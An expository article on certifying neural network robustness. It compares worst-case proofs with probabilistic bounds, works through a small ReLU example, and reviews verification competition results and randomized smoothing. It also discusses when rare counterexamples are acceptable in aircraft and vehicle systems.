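# Probabilistic and non-probabilistic robustness certificates, and when counterexamples can be tolerated in safety-critical systems

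## What is a robustness certificate, and what is a counterexample?

A robustness certificate is evidence that a neural network satisfies a stated condition over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. Engineers want such evidence for networks in aircraft, vehicles and industrial controllers because each test checks only one input, and there are usually infinitely many that could occur in use. A non-probabilistic certificate (also called deterministic or worst-case) is a proof that no input in the range breaks the condition. A probabilistic certificate is weaker. It gives an upper bound on how often violations occur, under an assumption about which inputs are likely.

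### Networks, properties and input regions

Verification treats a neural network as a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes a list of n numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel, or the speeds and bearings of two aircraft) and returns a list of m numbers. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has fixed the weights, a question about the network's behaviour has a definite mathematical answer, though it may be hard to find.

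*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the question in its standard form: given an input region X and a property ψ of the output, does ψ(f(x)) hold for every x in X? A counterexample is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) does not hold. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the property holds throughout X, and a proof that none exists establishes it.

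The most studied property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a correctly classified input x₀. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, then ε = 1/255 allows every pixel of an ordinary image to shift by one brightness level. A counterexample to local robustness is called an adversarial example in the machine learning literature. It is an image that a person can hardly tell from the original but that the network labels differently. A certificate of local robustness covers only the inputs near x₀, so it doesn't show that the network is robust around other images.

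Global robustness drops the reference point and requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. An image classifier that uses at least two labels cannot satisfy this literally, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Workable global properties therefore limit how fast the output may change, exempt inputs near a boundary, or concern something other than labels. Control systems suit such properties because they have few inputs, and those inputs are physical quantities. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems with two to six state variables in which a safety condition must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. They also describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an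 aircraft component. Some properties of these networks are local robustness, but others require the estimate to move in one direction as the inputs shift, or to fall within expected bounds whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

### A small example

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a single ReLU:

y = 0.1 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8)

The output counts as safe when y is positive. Over most of the square, x₁ + x₂ is below 1.8, so the ReLU gives zero and y = 0.1. At the corner (1, 1), however, the sum is 2, the ReLU gives 0.2, and y = −0.1, so this input is a counterexample to the claim that the output is always safe.

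The output is not positive wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.9, so the counterexamples fill a small triangle in the corner of the square. An input drawn at random would seldom land there, but a non-probabilistic certificate must cover every input, so the network cannot have one for the whole square. It can have one for a smaller region, such as the one where each input runs only from −1 to 0.94, because there the sum is at most 1.88 and y is at least 0.02. A certificate applies to a particular network, property and region, and changing any of them can make a certificate possible or rule it out.

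### How a verifier reaches an answer

The bad corner is easy to see in this example, but not in a network with thousands of inputs and neurons, where checking every input is infeasible. Most current verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, from the bounds on the previous layer.

The simplest version is interval bound propagation. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its weighted sums lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and b the constants. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the input to the ReLU lies between −3.8 and 0.2, its output between 0 and 0.2, and y between −0.1 and 0.1. A positive lower bound on y would have proved safety. The lower bound here is negative, which is inconclusive because the computed interval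 can be wider than the true range of y.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how the slack arises. If x₁ and x₂ again run from −1 to 1, adding their sum, x₁ + x₂, to their difference, x₁ − x₂, gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as independent, each between −2 and 2, even though both depend on the same inputs. It therefore gives a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width. Such errors compound over many layers.

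A tighter method, CROWN, keeps track of the dependence by bounding the output with linear functions of the original inputs. Its difficulty is the kink in the ReLU. When a neuron's input z can be either negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, CROWN replaces the kinked curve with the region between two straight lines. The upper one is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower one passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. In the example l = −3.8 and u = 0.2, so the ReLU's output is at most 0.05(z + 3.8). Substituting z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.8 gives

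y ≥ −0.05(x₁ + x₂).

The smallest value of the right-hand side is again −0.1, so the proof still fails, but this time the bound gives a candidate counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) finds the candidate by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive or zero, and to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. Both coefficients are negative here, so the candidate is (1, 1). The actual network outputs −0.1 at this point, so it is a real counterexample.

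Often the suspect turns out to be innocent. The linear bound is negative there but the network's true output is fine, and the verifier has learned only that its approximation is too coarse. It then splits the problem. This is branch and bound:

1. Take a case from the list of open cases and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise run the network on the suspect input. If the property fails there, stop and return the counterexample.
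4. If it does not fail, choose a neuron whose ReLU could be on or off, make one case of each, and put both on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds. Splitting helps because a ReLU whose state is known is a straight line and needs no approximation. In the example, the exact output is y = 0.1 in the "off" case, which settles that case. In the "on" case it is y = 1.9 − x₁ − x₂, and we can read the bad triangle from this formula.

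Much of the skill is in choosing which neuron to split. Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At the suspect input in their example, the approximation overstates the first neuron's output by 1.0 and the second's by 2.0, so splitting the second removes twice as much error, even though its narrower range suggests less uncertainty.

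A verifier can thus produce a proof, produce a counterexample, or run out of time. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can settle every claim given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because loose bounds can leave a true property unproved. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks. An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients in search of a violation, can supply counterexamples but never a proof, because the search can miss violations that exist. The 2026 competition included 60 problems designed to show this, some with counterexamples hidden from standard attacks. The strongest verifier found 45 of these counterexamples, while a deliberately simple baseline that relied on such an attack for its counterexamples found none.

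### Why complete verification is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known general method for finding one can take exponential time. Once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a violating input if there is one. But a network with 300 neurons of uncertain state has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, which is too many to check one by one.

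The other half of the proof encodes 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) gives 1 if the example clause fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, an output equal to 1 minus their sum reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A second output, the sum of max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) over the variables, rules out in-between values, because each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. A counterexample is then defined as an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Finding one is equivalent to solving the formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

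This describes the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Even disguised formulas can be solved at moderate size. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 of those in the 2026 competition, which had up to 100 variables each.

### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

The first case in aviation was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, on which Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex in 2017. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motions of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. The researchers wrote ten properties, which competitions now split into 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

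The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives tools 116 seconds for each of these queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186. Three tools also did so in 2026. Of the answers, 139 are proofs and 47 are counterexamples, so about a quarter of the queries on the field's best-known safety-critical networks end with a known violation.

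α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2025 it settled 2,575 queries in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problem sets differ, so the totals do not measure a year's progress. A fairer comparison is its count on 200 queries about two classifiers of CIFAR-100 photographs, which rose from 129 to 160. A team at Stony Brook University came second in 2026, settling 3,108 queries with a tool it had written in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

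The 2026 results of α,β-CROWN on some of the problem sets were as follows.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety conditions over a whole state space | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
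| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet tools proved all 18 of its queries, though some covered changes to only a single pixel. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the organisers of the transformer set had removed the queries that a basic method could prove. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This result calls for caution because the set also leaves out nearly every query with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

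Queries without such filtering give a better idea of routine use. Ladner and colleagues include a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries, 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (about 5 per cent) timed out, and for one network the share was 14 per cent. One CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84 per cent of images correctly but had certificates at ε = 2/255 for only 66 per cent. At ε = 8/255, the best network had certificates for about 35 per cent.

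Memory is the other constraint. Standard implementations keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. When they split the weights across two processors, peak memory use fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, and the bounds were bit-for-bit identical.

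Even if an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Since 2026 a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly, and one that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

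## What does it mean to certify that a property holds most of the time?

The small network in the example above is unsafe only in one tiny corner of its input square, and a probabilistic certificate can take that into account. Besides a network, a property and a region, it needs an input distribution D, which specifies how likely each input in the region is. The violation probability is

p = Pr[ψ(f(x)) fails], for x drawn from D,

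and the certificate's claim is that p ≤ p_max, where p_max is the tolerated rate. In other words, the property holds for an input drawn from D with probability at least 1 − p_max.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that an input pair falls in any part of the square is then that part's area divided by 4. The counterexamples fill the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.9. Its two short sides have length 0.1, so its area is 0.005 and p = 0.005/4 = 0.00125, or one input pair in 800. The claim is therefore true at a tolerated rate of 1% and false at 0.1%. Knowing that (1, 1) is a counterexample changes neither answer. The probability does depend on the distribution, since half of all input pairs would be counterexamples if x₁ and x₂ were instead independent and uniform between 0.9 and 1.

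In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi express the same claim as a margin, the largest value r such that the output is at least r with probability at least 1 − p_max. At a tolerated rate of zero, r is the worst output in the region, which is −0.1 in the example. It rises to −0.011 at a rate of 0.1% and to 0.1 at 1%, and it crosses zero at 0.125%, which is p.

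Even p = 0 is slightly weaker than having no counterexamples. If the constant in the network were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the only input without a positive output would be the corner (1, 1), and a single point has probability zero under a uniform distribution.

### Violation probability, confidence level and confidence score

We could calculate p here because we know the shape of the triangle. This is rarely possible for a large network, so the usual alternative is to draw inputs from D, run the network on them and count the violations, though the count depends partly on chance. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which p = 1%, and 100 independent draws contain no violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Finding no violations in 100 draws is therefore poor evidence that p is below 1%.

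For this reason, a bound from sampling comes with a confidence level, 1 − α. If we repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh draws, the bound would be correct in at least a fraction 1 − α of the repetitions. More sampling does not change the violation probability p, which depends on the network and D, while α describes the sampling procedure. The same data can support different bounds at different confidence levels. A thousand draws without a violation justify p ≤ 0.30% at 95% confidence and p ≤ 0.69% at 99.9% confidence. "Certified to 99.9%" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether 99.9% is the confidence level or a lower bound on the probability that the property holds.

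The confidence level is also not the probability that a particular certificate is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe their error bounds as "frequentist guarantees, not posterior probabilities". Giving a probability for an individual bound would require a prior belief about p.

The procedure checks whether a network compiled to run faster still gives the same labels as the original. It accepts when the data support p ≤ p_max, rejects when they show that p exceeds p_max by more than a chosen margin, and otherwise reports an inconclusive result. The probability of each kind of wrong verdict stays below a chosen limit. In 840 checks around individual inputs, with a tolerated rate (p_max) of 0.1% per perturbed input, it accepted 817 times, rejected 4 times and was inconclusive 19 times.

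A classifier's own confidence score is a separate quantity. Many classifiers use the softmax function to convert their outputs into scores that add up to 1. The score of label c is exp(f(x)_c) divided by the sum of exp(f(x)_j) over all labels j. With two labels and outputs of 5 and 0, the winning label scores 0.993. Doubling the weights and constants of the last layer would raise this score to 0.99995 but leave every label unchanged, so the counterexamples to local robustness and p would also stay the same. A high score on an input therefore does not guarantee that the inputs around it are safe.

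*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) combines all three quantities in one theorem. For example, the theorem could guarantee with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the inputs that the classifier scores at 0.9 or higher have a counterexample within a given distance. The 0.9 determines which inputs the claim covers, the 1% is the tolerated rate, and the 95% allows for an unrepresentative sample.

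### The claims a certificate can make

A property can hold "most of the time" in more than one sense. The theorem bounds the share of inputs that have any counterexample nearby, while p is the share of inputs that are themselves counterexamples. The table lists the main claims.

| Claim | Formal statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at all | ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in the region | One counterexample |
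| Violations are rare, by proof | p ≤ p_max | A set of counterexamples with total probability above p_max |
| Violations are rare, with stated confidence | p ≤ p_max, from a procedure that errs in at most a share α of runs | For the bound, a set of counterexamples with total probability above p_max; for the confidence level, evidence that the procedure errs more often than α |
| Most inputs have no counterexample nearby | Pr[some input within ε of x violates the property] ≤ p_max, for x drawn from D | A set of inputs with total probability above p_max, each with a counterexample within ε |

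A single counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim is that there are none. If a proved bound on p turns out to be wrong, the proof, its assumptions or the software must contain a mistake, whereas a bound from sampling can be wrong even if nobody made a mistake. An organisation that issues 1,000 certificates at 99% confidence should be prepared for about ten of them to be wrong. New samples can give strong statistical evidence against a bound, but they cannot disprove it.

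The claim about nearby counterexamples has to allow for exceptions among inputs close to a boundary between labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead adds a "cannot certify" label for such inputs. The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accepts a small share of failures. It replaces the slow certificate for each input with a faster substitute, and uses a sample of properly certified inputs to keep the substitute's failure rate below an adjustable limit. The claim may also come with a confidence level, as in the theorem of Blohm and colleagues.

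Under the uniform distribution, 0.125% of the small network's inputs are counterexamples, and about 0.44% have a counterexample within 0.05 in each coordinate. If the tolerated rate is 0.2%, the network meets it when only the counterexamples are counted, but exceeds it when every input near a counterexample is counted.

### How researchers define probabilistic robustness

The basic definition concerns a single input. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits it to Stefan Webb and colleagues, who proposed in 2018 to measure how likely a random perturbation is to change a classifier's answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, writes local probabilistic robustness as

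PR(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], for x′ drawn from a distribution on the inputs within ε of x,

where f(x) now stands for the label. It equals 1 − p when the property is "keep the same label".

Some definitions, such as the one in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compare the new label with the true one instead. If a network gives an image the same wrong label under every perturbation, the image scores 1 by Zhao's definition and 0 by this one. Similarly, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that non-probabilistic certificates can establish that a prediction is stable without establishing that it is correct.

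Averaging PR(x) over the inputs expected in use gives a measure for the whole network, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness. An average of 0.999 could mean that every input has a violation probability of 0.1%, or that one input in a thousand fails under every perturbation and the others never fail. These risks are very different if the failing inputs are, say, images of a particular road sign.

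Robey, Chamon and colleagues avoid this problem in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) by counting the inputs whose own violation probability is at most p_max. They trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers in several ways and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255. The figures below are percentages of test images. Those in the last column are estimates from uniformly random perturbations, so they are not certificates.

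| Training | Correct on the original image | Correct under attack | Correct on at least 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Against attacks (the PGD method) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

The network in the last row handles almost all random perturbations of most images, yet an attack finds a counterexample close to nearly every image. A low violation probability therefore does not show that counterexamples are absent. However, a region without counterexamples has p = 0 under every distribution on it. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for averages, that worst-case robustness is never higher than probabilistic robustness. The two are equal under the least favourable of all possible distributions, because a distribution can put all its weight on a counterexample.

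Training results show a similar asymmetry. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that training against attacks usually improves both kinds of robustness, while training for probabilistic robustness does little against attacks. In most of the comparisons, training against attacks even gave better probabilistic robustness than training for it directly, unlike in the CIFAR-10 results above.

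Probabilistic Lipschitzness concerns pairs of inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw x and x′ independently from D and require

Pr[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − p_max.

The condition is that for most pairs of close inputs, the outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. It applies to the whole input distribution and needs no reference input. It requires numerical outputs, so for a classifier we use the scores instead of the label. The condition does not ensure safety by itself. If we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the small network satisfies the condition with k = 2 for every pair of inputs, but its output is unsafe in the corner.

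Mangal and colleagues also propose an algorithm, which they had not yet tested. It computes a set of regions that contains every pair violating the condition, then samples inside those regions to estimate the total probability of the violating pairs. As they describe it, the last step compares this estimate directly with the tolerated rate, with no allowance for sampling error, so a positive answer would not yet bound the violation probability at a stated confidence level.

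None of these definitions takes account of how bad a violation is. Tail measures do. They use a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse, such as −y in the example. The ρ-essential supremum, with ρ set to p_max, is the smallest value that L exceeds with probability at most p_max. For L = −y, this is Anderson and Sojoudi's margin with the sign reversed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share p_max of cases. Robey and colleagues use it for training because it is easier to minimise. It can be written as

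CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, L − t)] / p_max }.

CVaR is never smaller than the ρ-essential supremum, so it gives a stricter test. The worst 0.2% of inputs to the small network have outputs from −0.1 to 0.026. The upper end is positive, so fewer than 0.2% of inputs are violations and the ordinary probabilistic claim is true. But their average output is −0.016, so a requirement that CVaR be at most zero would fail. Zhao also lists entropic value at risk, which bounds the tail using exponentials of the loss.

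### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing relies on random sampling, but as Zhao points out, its purpose is to certify a radius that contains no counterexample, not to bound the probability of a violation. This makes it easy to misclassify. *Robust Privacy* (2026), for example, follows the common convention of classifying it as probabilistic, in contrast to deterministic methods such as bound propagation.

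Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new one, g. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f gives most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The certificate is about g. To certify it around x, their procedure works as follows:

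1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label, A, as a guess at g(x).
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound q on the probability that f returns A. The bound is correct with confidence 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If q is greater than 1/2, return the label A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise abstain.

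Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If f returns A for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, q is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(q) is about 2.29. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.57. Distance is the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 can shift one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each.

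The radius comes from a worst-case argument, which is simplest with two labels. Suppose an attacker shifts x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of its probability may pass from the part of the input space that f labels A to the part that f labels B. We know little about f, so we must assume the arrangement that is worst for A. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with B on the side towards which the cloud is moving. In that case the probability of A falls from q to

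Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ).

This worst-case probability is greater than 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(q), so g returns A at every point within that distance. They also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

The claim is that there are no counterexamples inside the radius, as in the first row of the table of claims, but it comes with a confidence level. The probability α is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the procedure to return a label and radius for which the claim is false, not the share of inputs inside the radius that are counterexamples. Almost none of the samples fall inside the radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it by about 97, or 170 times the radius in the example. The procedure uses the samples to estimate how f behaves over a wide region around x, and the theorem turns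 this estimate into a statement about g close to x. The base classifier f may still have counterexamples well inside the radius.

Users of g also have to estimate its answers, because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues take a vote over noisy copies of the input and abstain when the vote is too close. For each prediction, the chance of returning a label other than g(x) is at most α. On ImageNet photographs with α = 0.001, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make abstention much more common by moving an input, within its certified radius, to a point where two labels are almost tied. A safety-critical system would therefore need a safe response to an abstention.

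Smoothing made certificates possible for ImageNet classifiers that other methods could not handle at the time, but it reduced accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly and had certificates of that radius for 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

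## When is it reasonable to accept known counterexamples?

A network can have known counterexamples and still meet a probabilistic claim, as the small network does at a tolerated rate of 1% per input. Researchers disagree about whether engineers should put such a network into an aircraft or a car. The case for doing so rests mainly on the difference between inputs that arise naturally and inputs that an attacker chooses.

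### The case for tolerance

Mangal and colleagues argue that local robustness makes sense when someone may attack the network but is often too strict otherwise. Inputs near a given one are not equally likely, and a violation at an input that will almost never occur may not matter in practice.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) compares neural networks with jet engines. Regulators certify engines even though engines occasionally fail. The manufacturer calculates the mean time between failures, and a safety analysis uses this figure to show that the engine system as a whole is safe enough. Levy and Katz propose treating a misclassification as a similar internal malfunction, triggered by a random disturbance such as a scratched camera lens or a disrupted signal. The analysis then needs the probability of a malfunction, which their method estimates from samples.

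According to Zhao, worst-case robustness matters for security, where an opponent picks the input, while the violation probability matters for safety, where the aim is to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human oversight. These safeguards may keep a counterexample in one network from endangering anyone.

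Refusing all counterexamples can also raise the lowest error a classifier can achieve. Robey and colleagues, who introduced probabilistically robust learning in 2022, prove this for linear classifiers that separate two normally distributed classes, when perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius ε. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, its lowest achievable error exceeds the lowest error achievable without perturbations by an amount that does not vanish as the number of dimensions d grows. If it may fail on a fixed share of perturbations, however small, the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

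Counterexamples that an attacker can easily reach may be very rare among random changes because images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker allowed to move it by up to a distance ε can go the full distance in the most harmful direction. A change drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε typically moves the image only about ε/55 in any fixed direction. If a flat boundary between labels lies ε/10 away, the attacker crosses it easily, but only about one random change in 70 million does. Natural disturbances may be more harmful than this suggests, because dirt on a lens or a low sun changes many pixels together, unlike uniform noise.

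### How large the gap is in trained networks

Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for probabilistic robustness. It had almost no resistance to attack, but it was correct on 93.77% of randomly perturbed images, averaged over 100 perturbations of each. Zhang and colleagues made similar measurements for PRBench, which covers 13 training methods, 10 network designs and 7 datasets. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. The noise is uniform, pixel values are between 0 and 1, and the last column uses a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner.

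| Training | Original images | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| With uniform noise added | 94.2 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0.0 |
| On the worst share of random perturbations (CVaR) | 89.9 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Against attacks (PGD) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 49.2 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 47.4 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers over the whole test set. The benchmark's own noise figures cover only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, so in the table they are multiplied by the network's accuracy on the original images. The hybrid method looks for the counterexample surrounded by the largest region of other counterexamples and trains on it.

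The standard network handles mild noise well but fails on every image under attack. Training against attacks lowers performance by about 9 percentage points under mild noise but raises it by about 35 under heavy noise, so it can be worthwhile even if nobody attacks the system.

The choice of denominator affects which method looks best. Among answers that were right without noise, 99.63% survive mild noise after training against attacks and 97.64% after standard training, which reverses the order in the table. The denominator also explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results, in which probabilistic training did better on the 99% test. As shares of the images that each network gets right without noise, those scores become about 94% for probabilistic training and 98% for training against attacks. Zhang and colleagues prefer to count only these images because they want to isolate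 the effect of noise. For a safety argument, the share of all inputs is more useful, since a wrong answer can do harm whether or not noise caused it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* provides some evidence against this. Its method perturbs each training image by a random walk that favours misclassification, and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme results. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 80.62% of correct predictions stayed correct under noise of scale 0.2, compared with 77.03% after PGD training. At a noise scale of 0.1, the two methods were almost equal. Under a PGD attack, this method's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training.

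Most of the gain came from the random walk, since the figure under heavy noise was still 79.81% without the weighting. The method reduces protection against attack a good deal for a modest gain under heavy noise, so it is sensible only if attacks are not a concern.

### When someone searches for the rare input

A low violation probability offers almost no protection against an attacker. If p is 10⁻⁶ per input and the attacker has a copy of the network, random sampling from the input distribution at 1,000 inputs a second would find a counterexample in about 17 minutes on average. Gradient-based search is usually far quicker. The attacker can then reuse that input repeatedly, when it does the most harm. Withstanding one attack is not good evidence of safety either. The CVaR-trained network in PRBench classified 33% of images correctly under a PGD attack and none under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

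Levy and Katz reply that widely deployed systems, for example in aerospace, are more likely to receive randomly perturbed inputs than malicious ones. This is plausible, but a rare attack can matter more than many random faults, so their argument holds only where attackers cannot influence the inputs. It fails for a public chatbot, whose users may search for prompts that defeat its safeguards.

Some work on aviation sets a stricter standard. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), a case study of interest to Airbus, argues that using neural networks in safety-critical systems will require a way to certify that no adversarial inputs exist. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) adds that a certifiable system would need global robustness, not just robustness around selected inputs. No classifier that uses two or more labels can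 be robust around every input, so even a strict standard needs exceptions, and the practical dispute is over which to allow.

*DEM* (2024) proposes certifying individual outputs in aerospace systems instead of the whole network. If a classification is correct, most inputs close to the one received should get the same label. The system can treat an answer that fails this test with caution. The test can catch isolated counterexamples, but one in the middle of a large region of wrong answers would pass. The hybrid training method in PRBench searches for such regions.

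### One network in a whole fleet

Small probabilities add up quickly when a network runs many times a second. Suppose that a vehicle's network has a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ per inference, where an inference is one run of the network on one input. It makes 10 inferences a second, and the vehicles in the fleet together drive for a million hours. The expected number of violations is

10⁻⁶ × 10 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 = 36,000.

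This is one violation for every 28 hours of driving. To bring the expected number for the fleet down to one, p would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per inference. Most of the 36,000 violations might be harmless, but the rest of the system would have to prevent them from causing harm.

Dependence between violations changes the danger but not the expected number of violations. Successive camera frames are similar, so a violation may persist from one frame to the next. If each episode lasts one second, the 36,000 violations form 3,600 episodes of ten wrong answers in a row. A rule that ignores a single odd frame would not stop these episodes.

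Adding a second copy of a network gives no protection against its counterexamples, because both copies give the same wrong answer when they receive the same input. Two aircraft engines, by contrast, wear separately, so the chance that wear makes both fail in the same hour is roughly the product of two small probabilities.

Failures can also be correlated across a fleet. Suppose that 1,000 cars pass a new sign and that each has a 0.1% chance of misreading it. If the failures are independent, one car will misread the sign on average. If the cause is the sign's design, there may be a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 cars misread it and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of misreadings is one in both cases, but the second could produce many accidents on the same day.

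Sharing one model across a fleet also has an advantage, because one car's failure can reveal a fault that a single update can correct in every car. But someone has to notice the first failure, and the update has to arrive before the same input does more harm.

### Some violations do more harm than others

A classifier can have a low overall error rate but a high error rate on the inputs where errors matter most. Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of stop signs and 0.01% of all other signs. If one sign in 100 is a stop sign, its overall error rate is about 0.06%. It would meet a tolerated rate of 0.1% while misreading one stop sign in 20.

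Levy and Katz found uneven rates in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. They took all 10,000 test images and estimated how often a random change of up to 0.04 in each pixel value leads to a wrong label with a confidence score above 0.6. The average estimate was 0.61% for trucks and 2.89% for cats. The mean over the ten classes, 1.64%, conceals a nearly fivefold difference. (Their method gave no result for about 10% of the images.)

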